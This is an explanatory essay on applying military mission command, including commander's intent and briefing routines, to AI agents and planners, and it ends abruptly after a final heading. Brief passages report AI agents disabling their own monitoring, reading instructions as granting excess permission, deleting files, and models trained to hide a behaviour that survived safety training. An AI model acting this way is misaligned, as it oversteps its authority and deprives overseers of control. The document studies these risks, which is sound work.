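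Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement and less on rules. Claude is meant to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its argument changed. Because waiting for a human can waste a lot of time on long tasks, Claude should look for ways to ask a question while it keeps working, or make choices that are visible and easy to reverse. The best time to pause is just before a destructive action. This guidance is closer than the Army's "when in doubt, act" to the theory's calculation of when asking is worthwhile, because it takes account of whether anyone can undo the mistake.

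In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models that ranks human control above finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, THE Journal reported that month in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

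Disciplined initiative has a limit similar to Microsoft's rule, since the Army doesn't let a captain break the rules of engagement to complete a mission. The two differ when orders no longer fit the situation. A captain who stays on the hill while the division is stuck on the wrong bank has neglected a duty, whereas a model that stops and reports failure has done what Microsoft asked. Anthropic similarly would much rather Claude report that it can't see how to do a task than subvert a safeguard. This is sensible for most office work, since a late sales report rarely does much harm, but it would be less sensible for an agent running something that gets worse while it waits.

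### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's February 2026 study of how people use Claude Code, its agent for writing software, found that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest (study reprinted in The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026). The comparison used 500,000 interactive sessions, according to chart notes in MarketNews. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked in 16.4 percent of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1 percent, according to Cosmic JS, a software company that wrote about the results.

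Anthropic also sorted the occasions on which Claude stopped by reason. The most common were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only the 13 percent are clearly about underspecified instructions, though offering a choice can serve the same purpose, especially when the user hasn't decided what they want. The missing passwords are also gaps, but they force the agent to stop, which a missing constraint does not.

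Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it stops. The study counted the questions Claude asked, but not the times it guessed when it should have asked. The higher rate of questions on harder tasks could mean that Claude notices its own uncertainty, or only that it asks more whenever a task looks complicated. Users' interruptions give some idea of what it missed, since about a third were to supply missing technical context or correct the agent.

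Experienced users interrupt the agent more often than new users, but they also let it take more actions without approving each one. They seem to have moved from approving actions in advance to watching and objecting, much as an Army commander can object when subordinates report what they intend to do and then do it. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic also released better models in those months, so the figures don't show that interrupting less improves the work.

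### Tests of asking and assuming

Records of real use rarely show what the user had in mind, so benchmarks such as the one by Huang and colleagues start with a complete request and remove something from it.

*Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya et al., 2025) tested how AI agents handle vague reports of real software faults. The researchers had a language model rewrite each report more vaguely, then gave agents the full report, the vague one, or the vague one with a simulated user who knew the details and could answer questions. Being able to ask questions improved results on the vague reports by up to 74 percent. But the agents were poor at telling vague reports from complete ones, and mostly went ahead without asking unless the researchers encouraged them to ask.

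An agent also has to ask the right question. In *QuestBench* (2025), Li, Kim and Wang gave models problems that each lacked one necessary fact and asked them to choose, from a list, the question that would supply it. Models did well on school mathematics but chose correctly only 40 to 50 percent of the time on logic and planning problems. They often chose the wrong question even for problems they could solve when given all the facts.

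These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are probably out of date. The distinction between solving a problem and noticing what is missing from it still matters. Ordinary benchmarks use fully specified problems, so progress on them measures only the ability to solve problems.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

People often supply the missing parts of a request later. The sales manager might ask for a report, then say which spreadsheet to use, then add that returns don't count. Laban and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested 15 models by splitting complete instructions into pieces and having a simulated user reveal them one turn at a time, in more than 200,000 conversations.

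Average performance was 39 percent lower when models received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. Models did almost as well with the same pieces in a single message as with the original wording, so spreading the pieces across messages caused most of the loss. It made the models' best attempts only a little worse, but their results varied much more from one run to the next.

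The models usually went wrong by guessing too early. A model with a third of the instruction would write a full answer, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then patch that answer as new facts arrived instead of reconsidering it. Shattuck's captains who stuck to their mission after events had made it obsolete made a similar mistake, though the news they ignored was about the enemy, not about what their commander wanted. The researchers advise users to gather everything into one message and start a new conversation with it.

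The study's conversations were artificial and all began with incomplete instructions, which probably makes the problem look worse than it is in ordinary use. Its models also predate agents that work for hours at a time, so the 39 percent figure shouldn't be applied to those agents. A newer agent that still commits to an early guess could do more damage, because it may already have sent the report to the board by the time the manager mentions the right spreadsheet.

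### Reading too much into an instruction

An agent can also infer more than the user meant. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, by She, Liang and Kang (2026), gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "handle" some requests. The agent pays the overdue tickets among them, but the user might instead have wanted to reject them or just see a list. In OpenAI's 2025 example, an assistant told to "clean up my desktop" deletes all the files.

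In October 2026, the ABC News article *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* covered an OpenAI report of agents that had interpreted routine instructions as giving them more permission than anyone intended.

An assistant can overstep even when it is trying to help. OpenAI's previous Spec gave the example of a user having trouble with a colleague. The assistant could suggest how to approach the colleague, but it should never message them on its own initiative. Access to past conversations adds to the risk because it gives the model more to guess from. So under the new version, models shouldn't overgeneralise from what they know about someone or let it override the details of the current request. They also shouldn't assume that a user wants a slanted answer merely because the user would probably like one.

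Training an agent against one of these failures risks encouraging the other. Shattuck and Woods described the same trade-off for nuclear plant operators. Developers could instead leave the agent's behavior as it is and check each action before the agent takes it.

### Tracing each action to the request

She and colleagues built such a check, called ProvenanceGuard. It sits between the agent and its tools and lets a proposed action through only if it can trace the action to the user's request, the tools' documentation or the results of earlier steps. Otherwise it blocks the action and can ask the user to confirm or clarify.

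The check has three stages, and the first asks whether the agent has picked a suitable tool. In She and colleagues' notation, t is the tool, q the user's request, D the set of tool documents, and S the possible subtasks, each small enough for one use of a tool:

ToolProven(t, q, D) = there is a document d in D and a subtask s in S such that SpecifiedBy(t, d) and ContributeTo(s, q) and RelevantTo(d, s)

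The tool an agent uses must match its documentation, the documentation must fit some subtask, and that subtask must help with what the user asked for. Suppose a user writes "request $30 from Daniel" and the agent proposes to use a money-transfer tool. The tool's documentation fits the subtask of sending Daniel money, but sending him money doesn't help to request money from him, so the agent can't proceed.

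The second stage checks that each detail the agent has filled in, such as the amount or the recipient, comes from something in the context. An invented account number would fail. The third stage checks whether the action reflects the only reasonable reading of the request.

The sales report example shows why the third stage is needed. The agent proposes to open the half-finished export. This passes the first two stages because opening a file is a suitable step and the file's name comes straight from the folder's file list. But the finance team's spreadsheet fits the request equally well, so the check should stop the agent and ask the manager which one to use.

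She and colleagues compared ProvenanceGuard with the more common method of asking a language model whether an action is acceptable. They used two sets of agent tasks and averaged the results over 11 underlying models.

| | Asking a model directly | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on misaligned actions, Agent-SafetyBench | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Error rate on misaligned actions, WorkBench | 32.4% | 18.7% |
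| Interventions in tasks the agent completed successfully, WorkBench | 31.2% | 13.0% |

The first column shows that a model whose only job was to spot unwanted actions missed between a third and almost half of them. The structured check caught more mistakes and interrupted fewer tasks that were going well. On WorkBench it still missed nearly one in five, and its extra stages make it slower and more expensive, though using smaller models reduces the expense.

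Tracing also depends on what the context contains. If the agent decides to open the customer records in the next folder, it can point out that they concern sales. Nothing the manager wrote forbids opening them, so the action might well pass all three stages even if it breaks an unwritten rule.

The third stage is much stricter than the Army's default. It would probably stop the captain at the river from moving to the ford, since staying on the hill is also a reasonable reading of the order. That strictness suits an agent whose user can answer in a minute much better than one whose user can't be reached.

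### Leaving fields blank

Another approach is to stop the language model from filling gaps. *OrbitTAMP* (Takubo, Gammelli and colleagues, 2026) does this for spacecraft that fly close to one another for inspection, repair or refuelling. An operator might tell a spacecraft to approach a target slowly from behind, circle it for two orbits, then retreat to a distance of 50 metres. An engineer would recognise the manoeuvre at once, but the command doesn't give the length of each phase or the points the spacecraft should pass through.

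The language model first turns the command into a form with fields for the sequence of manoeuvres, their durations, the total flight time, and the waypoints. It fills in only the fields that the command directly supports and marks the rest as unspecified. A field can also be partly filled, so a duration can be a range, and a waypoint can be a general region or a position with some coordinates missing.

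Specialised planning software then completes the form in stages. It lists the sequences of manoeuvres that are possible and consistent with the operator's command, then chooses durations and then waypoints. It then calculates a trajectory and checks that it is physically possible and safe. No stage may change a field filled in from the operator's command, so the operator can compare the finished plan with the original request line by line.

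In tests on 300 computer-generated commands, the strongest language models filled in the form exactly right 98 percent of the time, substantially better than when a model wrote the whole plan directly. A much smaller model got 75 percent right, which rose to 88 percent when a checking program pointed out errors and let it try again. The 98 percent figure is probably optimistic for real use, because a tired operator would type less tidy commands.

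The design works because most of the blanks are details that the operator is happy to leave open, as a commander leaves the method to a captain. It would work less well for the sales report, where the manager has a specific spreadsheet in mind and planning software could not work out which one, so the agent should ask when that field is blank. OpenAI's 2025 Spec suggested a similar record of the agreed scope, with fields for permitted tools, the deadline and the maximum cost, which an agent could show to the user.

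OrbitTAMP also fills in defaults when the operator gives no hard constraints, such as a fuel limit or a keep-out zone. Engineers have presumably chosen sensible defaults for spacecraft, but an operator who needed a wider keep-out zone than usual and forgot to mention it would get a complete and valid plan with the wrong zone.

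## Proposals to direct military AI by commander's intent

Several officers and researchers have proposed directing machines by commander's intent, which is one paragraph of a battalion order that can run to many pages. Some think of the machine as a junior commander, while others would build the commander's wishes into the equipment or add the machine to the staff.

### Commanding agents as subordinates

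In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026), Major Cody Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer, argues that the Pentagon should treat AI agents as subordinates. Commanders would give them a mission and an intent, test them on real tasks, and expect them to carry on if cut off from headquarters. Nichols therefore wants units to run models on computers they control, since an enemy or a contract dispute can cut off access to a vendor's data centre.

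Nichols doesn't think responsibility can pass down to an agent with the task. An army can retrain, relieve or punish a soldier who fails, but an agent has no career to lose and, in law, no guilty mind. The commander who fielded it therefore has to own all the risk. That includes the risk from tasks no human wrote, since agents can create other agents and give them work. Agents may also fail together, because thousands of them can run on the same flawed model.

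The evidence that agents can follow an intent comes from a hobby project in Nichols's Maryland basement, where dozens of agents look for underpriced AI hardware and buy it before resellers do. Nichols admits that nobody audits the project and that it doesn't carry over to combat. Success is also easy to measure, since anyone can check whether a graphics card was cheap.

Nichols would build trust by watching how agents perform, especially when cut off, and does not describe anything like a confirmation brief. A commander would learn that an agent had misread the intent from what it did, which is acceptable when the mission is buying graphics cards.

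Another part of the plan fits poorly with calling the agent a "subordinate". Engineers would remove the refusals that vendors train into models and retrain the models on the law of war, and officials would test the result before a unit received it. A soldier has to refuse an order to shoot prisoners, but an agent without its original refusals would refuse only if the new training had worked.

Nichols proposes starting with about six officers, who would each command a unit of AI agents for a year with ten human staff, including a lawyer and a technical certifying officer. The units would begin with intelligence and cyber operations and would not use physical force. Each unit would keep its mission orders, model versions, the tasks its agents gave one another, and a record of every human intervention. These records would provide evidence of how well the approach works.

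### Building the intent into the system

In *Synthesized Command & Control* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University argue that asking a human to approve a particular strike comes far too late, because by then the AI system has chosen what the human sees. Their approach, SYNTHComm, would embed the commander's intent, operational constraints and governance rules in the system itself, so that these shape its behaviour throughout.

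*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) sorts military AI into five levels of autonomy. An AI planner belongs at the second, "advisory AI", where a human still decides but the system ranks the options and shapes the plans. Annett and Giordano think the danger at this level is that the system frames the problem before the commander deliberates, so they want people to question the assumptions behind its advice. Other safeguards include mandatory human checkpoints when a situation escalates past a set threshold, and decision logs that others can audit.

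Commanders would adjust the level of autonomy to the mission and the risk, much as they do with human units. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, an earlier essay from the university's Institute for National Strategic Studies, gives the example of allowing more latitude to systems that sort intelligence while requiring immediate human approval for designating and engaging targets.

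SYNTHComm is a proposal, and *Losing the Loop* doesn't explain how engineers would encode a commander's intent. They would have to translate it, and a mistake in the translation would affect everything the system did. Commanders also revise their intent, sometimes within days, so somebody would have to update the encoding and check it again.

### Mission command with a robot

Hepworth and colleagues ask whether each principle of mission command could apply to a machine. They compare their answers with those the analyst Robert Bunker gave in 2020.

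| Principle | Bunker, 2020 | Hepworth and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | In part | Yes, as functional confidence |
| Commander's intent | In part | Yes |
| Mission orders | In part | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | In part | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

They still reject mutual trust between commander and machine because a machine can't trust its commander. But the commander can have confidence in the machine, and they think this may be enough. They also think a machine is suited to accepting risk because it can put numbers on risks.

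The other changes rest largely on a fictional story. An infantry unit under fire has a badly wounded soldier, and aircraft can't reach them. The commander tells an uncrewed ground vehicle, in ordinary language, to take the soldier to surgery. The vehicle offers three routes with different risks, and the commander picks the middle one and puts concealment ahead of speed. The vehicle must report if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits. If a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey time, it must notify the commander and make a recommendation. It then gives a backbrief covering the mission, the route and the main constraints.

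On the way, the vehicle slows down to raise less dust. This adds 2 or 3 percent, so it carries on and reports the change. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle sends a message, learns that the message failed, and takes the detour anyway. The commander hears of this partway through and approves.

Hepworth and colleagues invented both the vehicle and the outcome, so the story illustrates what mission command with a robot might look like but isn't evidence that a robot could do it. They acknowledge that researchers have measured how well people understand machines, but have neither defined nor measured how well machines understand people. That makes the two "yes" answers on understanding and intent hard to test.

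The order required the vehicle to notify the commander, but neither the order nor the story's backbrief settled whether it had to wait for an answer. The commander and the vehicle could have agreed on this before it left if the commander had asked, "What will you do if I don't reply?"

### An AI staff

Benjamin Jensen's team favours AI staffs that keep revising their options in continual exchange with a commander. This gives the commander many chances to correct a misreading of intent, compared with one or two in a single briefing. The approach depends on the commander having time to respond and on the system presenting its proposals as options rather than decisions.

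An article in Military Strategy Magazine opens with an imagined case in which a drone swarm approaches Romania. Without being asked, a planning system fills an officer's screen with strike orders, new tasks for air defence units and a template for notifying NATO under Article 5, the alliance's collective defence clause. The orders might be sensible, but they are based on a decision the officer hasn't made.

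### A planner that reads the order

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes an AI planner that would generate courses of action, which are possible plans for carrying out a mission. It would follow the same four stages of military procedure as a human staff. Park works at South Korea's defence ministry and Kim at its defence research agency.

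In the first stage, mission analysis, a language model reads the written order from higher headquarters. It looks for the intent of the commanders one and two levels up (for a brigade, the division and the corps), extracts the stated tasks and the purpose of the operation, then derives implied tasks. In one simple example, a unit must secure an objective so that the forces behind it can manoeuvre. The planner adds the implied task of securing the road to the objective, notes a river as a constraint, and records the end state, that the enemy in the area is no longer a threat.

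The planner combines this reading with terrain, weather and reports of the enemy. It uses enemy doctrine to estimate where unseen enemy units probably are. Its map shows observed units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines.

In the second stage, the planner generates courses of action. In the worked example, a battalion must secure a hill and a road against about two enemy companies and a platoon, with most of another company behind them. In the third stage, the planner simulates a battle between each option and the enemy's most likely plan. In the fourth, it compares the options by probability of success, expected damage and reliability, and recommends one. The commander makes the final decision.

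Park and colleagues present a design but no experimental evidence that it would work, and they leave tests in simulation to future work. They consider current AI good enough to generate all the possible options, but they support this only with a simplified illustration.

They also don't describe a step where the planner shows the commander its reading of the order and waits for a correction. They come close, because they want the system to explain itself at every stage and think mission analysis needs more precision than any other stage. But they describe in detail what the commander would see only for the last stage, when the options are ready.

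That is late to find a misreading. Suppose the planner takes the river brigade's "over the river by dawn" to mean that the first tanks must be across by then, when the brigade means the last battalion. It would judge every option by the wrong deadline. The comparison, with reasons for each score, would look careful and correct to the commander because all the options would share the mistake.

### What US policy requires

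President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. One aim of the update is to ensure that the AI systems the military adopts "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". Nichols takes "respect" to imply that a system has the discretion to follow or break a rule, as a subordinate does.

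The memorandum gives little support for that reading. It defines the chain of command as a succession of "individuals" who exercise authority, so an AI agent that gives tasks to other agents would seem to fall outside it. The memorandum is partly concerned with vendors, and requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially alter a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. According to a summary in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz, Council on Foreign Relations), it also places accountability for AI within the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators.

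Commander's intent doesn't appear in the memorandum. Its closest requirements are that systems be steerable, meaning people can shape their behaviour to pursue given objectives, and controllable, meaning people can monitor them and take corrective action. A planner could meet both requirements without showing a commander how it had interpreted an order.

The memorandum ordered an update to the Department of Defense's 2023 directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons. Nichols points out that the directive excludes autonomous cyber capabilities and systems that aren't weapons. It therefore usually wouldn't cover a planner that only drafts options for a staff. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, argues for treating the software that selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. The directive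 would then cover some planners, but probably not one that plans a river crossing.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite. Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the danger if the new version shortened testing or left commanders and operators less room to apply their own judgement before using force.

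The update was still pending on 24 July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, in Just Security, recommended tighter definitions. The 90-day deadline passed in early September. Any reissue of the directive since then has received little publicity.

The Pentagon has been more public about organisation. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and a target of 1 October 2027 for starting operations. The command's approved mission is mostly about building and sustaining large numbers of affordable unmanned systems.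 How a commander should convey intent to these systems is a question for later doctrine.

### What a planner's brief would contain

An AI planner could give a confirmation brief before it generates options and a backbrief before the commander chooses one. The table separates what already appears in a system or proposal from what is only an extrapolation from army practice and the theory of asking.

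| Step | Already in a system or proposal | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation brief: purpose and end state | Park and colleagues' design extracts both; the fictional vehicle of Hepworth and colleagues confirms its mission | Showing the reading to the commander before planning starts |
| Confirmation brief: assumptions filled in | OrbitTAMP marks what the operator left unspecified; OpenAI's 2025 Spec has an agent list its assumptions | Doing this for a commander's intent |
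| Backbrief: options rejected | Both military designs compare the options they present | Listing options that the planner dropped earlier |
| Backbrief: answers to surprises | None of the proposals above | The whole step, adapted from Shattuck's training method |
| Backbrief: when to stop and ask | The fictional vehicle has thresholds; Annett and Giordano want checkpoints | Agreeing what happens if nobody answers |
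| Backbrief: decisions reserved to humans | The final choice of plan; approval of targets | Trade-offs hidden inside the planner's scores |

Suppose the battalion commander in the river example has a planner that has just read the brigade's order. Its restatement might be:

> The battalion takes the bridge by two in the morning so that the division can cross the river by dawn and reach the coast road before the enemy's reserves do. When we finish, tanks can still cross the bridge and no enemy observer can see the crossing.

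Each clause should link to the passage it came from. A fluent restatement is weak evidence of understanding, because language models paraphrase well whether or not they will use the information later. The restatement is useful mainly because the commander has read the same order and can check it. The commander could write a one-sentence version first and then look for differences, as in Shattuck's exercise, so that the planner's wording doesn't influence the commander's.

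The commander would probably catch most errors by reading the list of assumptions. In this example, the planner might assume that the dawn deadline applies to the last battalion, that the bridge can carry tanks, that the high ground matters only because of enemy observers, and that the ford upstream is too deep for vehicles. Following the convention in Park and colleagues' map, the planner could use solid lines for what is in the order and dashed lines for what it has inferred.

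A complete list would be too long to read, so the planner needs a rule for what to include. It could plan quickly under each plausible reading and compare the results. If both readings of "by dawn" lead to the same plan, it can record its assumption and continue. If one reading means attacking an hour earlier, it should ask before continuing. Later stages shouldn't be able to alter an entry the commander has corrected, just as OrbitTAMP protects an operator's instructions from later changes.

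The planner can list only the assumptions it has detected. A staff officer or a different model could read the order independently and compare lists, which would help find gaps the planner missed. However, two models trained on similar material might miss the same gaps.

The backbrief would then explain the recommended plan and the main options the planner rejected. Comparing three finished options doesn't help if the planner has already discarded the best one. The planner might report that it rejected the ford because its map data gives a depth of five feet, which a sergeant who waded across that afternoon could quickly correct. It should report only the rejected options it would have recommended if one assumption were different, or the list would again be too long.

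A commander can test how a planner handles surprises more directly than how a captain does. A captain can only describe what the company would do if the bridge were gone, but the staff can enter the loss of the bridge into the planner as a fact and see what plan it produces. They can also repeat the test ten times with small changes, because these systems' answers vary from one run to the next. If the planner keeps assigning troops to the destroyed bridge, it hasn't used the commander's purpose, however well it restated it. The commander should write down an answer before seeing the planner's.

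When a planner should stop and ask depends on whether it only drafts plans or also carries them out. If it only drafts them, stopping does little harm, so it can ask whenever a new report contradicts one of its listed assumptions or two higher commanders' aims conflict. If it also carries them out, it needs limits like the vehicle's 5 percent and an agreed default for when it gets no reply. One sensible default would be to continue with steps it can undo and hold off on those it can't, unless waiting would be clearly worse. The commander should define that exception in advance, because that is where the planner is most likely to guess wrong.

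Finally, the brief should list the decisions that the planner leaves to people. Park and colleagues reserve the final choice of plan for people, but some decisions come earlier and are less visible. Their planner would compare options by probability of success and expected damage, then recommend one. To do that, it has to give casualties some weight, which a commander who saw only the ranking wouldn't know. Suppose one plan has an 80 percent chance of success with 40 expected casualties, and another has a 70 percent chance with 15 expected casualties. The planner should show both sets of figures and leave the ranking to the commander.

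## Whether the practices carry over to AI planners

An AI planner that briefs its commander copies an army routine, and the copy will help only if whatever makes the routine work for officers also holds for software. The argument for using mission command as a template has six premises:

1. There is a settled aim to convey.
2. Whoever states the aim and whoever receives it share enough doctrine, training and vocabulary to fill in what the statement leaves out.
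3. A subordinate who can explain a plan has understood the aim.
4. The subordinate wants the commander to succeed, and answers for failure.
5. If one subordinate misreads the intent, the mistake stays within that unit.
6. Armies have tested the practices.

A designer who could rely on all six assumptions could adopt the whole approach, including the duty to act without asking. None of the six holds perfectly for officers either, so the fair comparison for AI planners is with real captains.

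### Aims that nobody has settled

Tactical orders usually have a settled aim behind them. By the time an order reaches the company at the river, the division has decided to cross, and somebody knows whatever the order leaves out and can be asked about it.

Suppose that in a confirmation brief the planner restates "over the river by dawn" as "the last battalion is across by dawn". A brigade commander who meant the first tanks will object immediately, but one who had never considered the question may find the restatement sensible and agree to it. The staff will then treat the aim as confirmed, even though it came from the planner.

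Presidents are the clearest example of people who have to start without a settled aim. *Mending the Broken Dialogue* (Davidson, Brooking and Fernandes, 2016) describes how military planners expect the president to specify an end state before detailed planning begins, but the president can't choose one sensibly without knowing what each would cost and risk. Martin Dempsey, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought elected officials were "hard-wired to ask for options first and then reverse-engineer objectives", and that the military did the opposite. In *Towards a Concept of Good Civilian Guidance* (2020), Friend and Karlin recall the director of the Joint Staff making the same complaint in 2015: "We want objectives, they want options." The Strategy Bridge's *Improving Advice and Earning Autonomy* (2017) partly takes the politicians' side, arguing that they almost always need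 to know the likely commitment, costs and risks before they decide.

Leaders may also have reasons to keep an aim vague. A formal request for war plans can leak, and choosing a course of action gives some control to the agencies that carry it out. Davidson and colleagues describe how this affected planning during the Syrian civil war. The National Security Council never formally stated an intent to intervene directly, so the Pentagon spent two years in its crisis planning process, which is meant for quick decisions, while events made one option after another obsolete. An AI planner that insisted on a clear end state would have got no answer, or one that somebody invented to get the planning started.

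The Pentagon's reviews of war plans, which officers often call in-progress reviews, are a partial remedy. Under the Department of Defense's *Plan Review and Approval Process* (2020), a regional commander's plan normally goes to the Secretary of Defense in three steps. In the first, mission analysis, the commander brings a proposed mission and a draft intent, and the secretary can ask for more options or issue new guidance. The two agree on objectives, end states, assumptions and what would count as success. The second step, concept approval, covers the course of action, the forces and the risk. The third, plan approval, covers whether the military could carry out the plan. Officials record the decisions in a memorandum, and the commander can ask for more guidance at any point.

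Mission analysis serves as a confirmation brief and the later steps as a backbrief, except that the superior may also leave with a clearer aim. Joint doctrine had already moved in this direction. The 2017 revision of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning* added a requirement that regional commands offer several feasible options. A commander given no objectives may also propose some before detailed planning starts, according to The Lightning Press' *JP 5-0, Joint Planning* (2017).

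The reviews can help form an aim, but they are a limited model for AI planners. They deal with plans for wars that may never happen, on a schedule that officials set a year ahead, and every plan must still meet "directed end-states" that someone has to set. The Pentagon restricts who can see war plans, so outsiders can't check how often a review has changed an aim.

A better public example is Dempsey's letter to Senator Carl Levin, written about two years into the Syria planning. It set out five military options, each with its own end state, costs and risks. The letter showed lawmakers that the options were expensive, slow and inconclusive, though it didn't resolve the crisis.

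An AI planner could draft such a list in minutes, whereas civilians could wait weeks for the Pentagon to produce one viable option. The danger is that the planner's rough options would look finished. Davidson and colleagues found that military advisers are reluctant to give quick estimates that might prove unworkable, but nothing similar stops software from producing them.

If a commander may not have settled on an aim, the planner should offer competing end states and mark the choice as open. The planner can test whether the aim is settled by offering two restatements of it that can't both be right. A commander with a settled aim will usually reject one at once.

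### Reading the manuals and serving with the commander

A large language model has probably read more military doctrine than any officer. This is of some use because, in the U.S. Army's account, shared understanding starts with doctrine and a common professional language, which let even hastily assembled units work effectively. Units change hands often in a large war, so commanders have to assume that a team they have never met is basically competent. One could treat an AI planner the same way, as a capable captain who arrived yesterday from another division.

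That captain still knows a lot that isn't in the manuals, such as how long it takes to get a hundred tired people moving in the dark. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process And Mission Command* quotes John Boyd, a US Air Force strategist, who thought the secret of German command lay in "what's unstated or not communicated to one another". In Pigeau and McCann's terms, the AI planner has much of the military layer of implicit intent and almost none of the personal one. For example, it has no information about the battalion commander's hatred of unreported moves unless someone supplies it.

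Armies have changed what "mission command" and "backbrief" mean, and a few of Shattuck's captains disagreed with their battalion commanders about what "delay" meant. A planner that assumes the most common meaning in its training data may misunderstand how its unit uses a term, so its restatement should define the terms that the plan depends on.

Serving together may matter less than Pigeau and McCann's theory implies, since Shattuck, using a small sample, saw no sign that it helped. An AI planner can also read every order and correction a commander has ever issued, which few new captains do.

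But the Army regards shared understanding as perishable, and with an AI planner it can be lost overnight if a vendor installs a new version. The new version may interpret the same file of old orders differently, so a unit should probably treat it as a new officer and repeat the briefings and tests.

### Three hundred surprises

When a captain explains a plan, the commander learns something about how the captain will behave, because explaining a plan and carrying it out require much of the same understanding. Some captains could restate a plan they didn't understand, but few could also give convincing answers to several questions about what they would do if, for example, a bridge were gone.

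With a language model, the link between explaining and doing may be much looser, and asking for its sources doesn't solve this. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, argue that showing which data a system relied on doesn't explain whether an action should happen, because "data citation is not moral reasoning." The same problem applies to ordinary tactics, where a planner could cite the right paragraph of the brigade's order beside every line of a plan that leaves the division on the wrong side of the river.

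The commander doesn't have to rely on the explanation, though, because an AI planner can be tested in far more surprise situations than a person can. Each captain in Shattuck's experiment faced two, and a captain who gets such situations wrong half the time still has one chance in four of handling both well. An AI planner could face 300 in an evening. If it failed more than one time in a hundred, it would have less than a 5 percent chance of handling them all well.

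This calculation assumes that the 300 situations are a fair sample of what the operation will bring, and a fair sample is hard to choose for AI systems. Nichols reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a robotics task rated at 30 hours of human work six times out of six, but twice failed one rated at ten seconds that a much older model had completed. The staff can assume that an officer who can plan a river crossing can also read a map, but they should test an AI planner on easy tasks as well as hard ones.

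A clean record can also mislead. Nichols mentions an experiment in which Anthropic trained models to hide a behaviour, and the behaviour survived safety training. In three other Anthropic tests, a configuration mistake gave models internet access that their prompts said they lacked, and the tests caused real-world incidents. Staff who tell an AI planner that it is only in an exercise should make sure its orders cannot reach real units.

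Someone also has to mark the answers. At a minute each, 300 answers would take a commander five hours, which few can spare the day before an operation. The staff could do most of the marking months earlier with old orders, and ask the commander to judge only the answers to twenty or so surprises about the order in hand. A simple program can catch the crudest failures, such as a plan that sends tanks over a bridge the staff has recorded as destroyed.

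### Motive, blame and trust

Boyd described the German approach as a contract in which subordinates agree to serve the superior's intent and get wide freedom in return. Software can't agree to anything, and it has nothing to lose. A court can convict and punish a commander but not a robot. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence* treats this as a serious objection even if machines make fewer mistakes, because courts protect people from arbitrary state action by holding somebody to account.

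Human subordinates don't reliably keep the contract either, as Steinmetz and François showed. An AI planner has no career to advance, but its training may have rewarded plans that evaluators liked, which could teach it to overstate the chance of success. In both cases, the commander has to find out what the subordinate is aiming at. Armies do this by selecting officers, watching them for years and removing the bad ones. The equivalents for software are testing it, limiting what it can do and replacing the version.

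Replacing the captain with a machine would leave the commander just as responsible as before, because commanders keep responsibility when they delegate authority. It would also remove the captain's own accountability, which gave the captain a reason to think twice before leaving the hill and gave investigators someone to question afterwards.

Nichols concludes that the commander must own all of the risk. Hepworth and colleagues would rely more on controls across the whole team and throughout the system's life, from design and testing to use. Spreading the controls seems fairer, since a battalion commander can't detect a flaw that a vendor introduced in training. The commander could answer for reading the planner's assumptions, running the tests and setting the limits, while whoever certified the version answers for flaws that certification should have caught. People who share responsibility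 can easily leave it to each other, so the Army would need to write down who answers for what before the operation.

The Army expects subordinates to take more initiative when they believe their commander trusts them and will back their decisions. A machine doesn't need that encouragement, so the only trust that matters is the commander's trust in the machine, which should match how well the machine performs.

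People easily misjudge why a machine behaves as it does. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that always stays close to the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in its algorithm. Soldiers might conclude that it had bonded with the sergeant and start treating it like the platoon's working dog. Confidence in a person can reasonably carry over from one task to another, since it rests partly on character. But the Claude results were uneven, so confidence in a planner should probably be limited to the kinds of task it has passed.

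### Ten planners, one mistake

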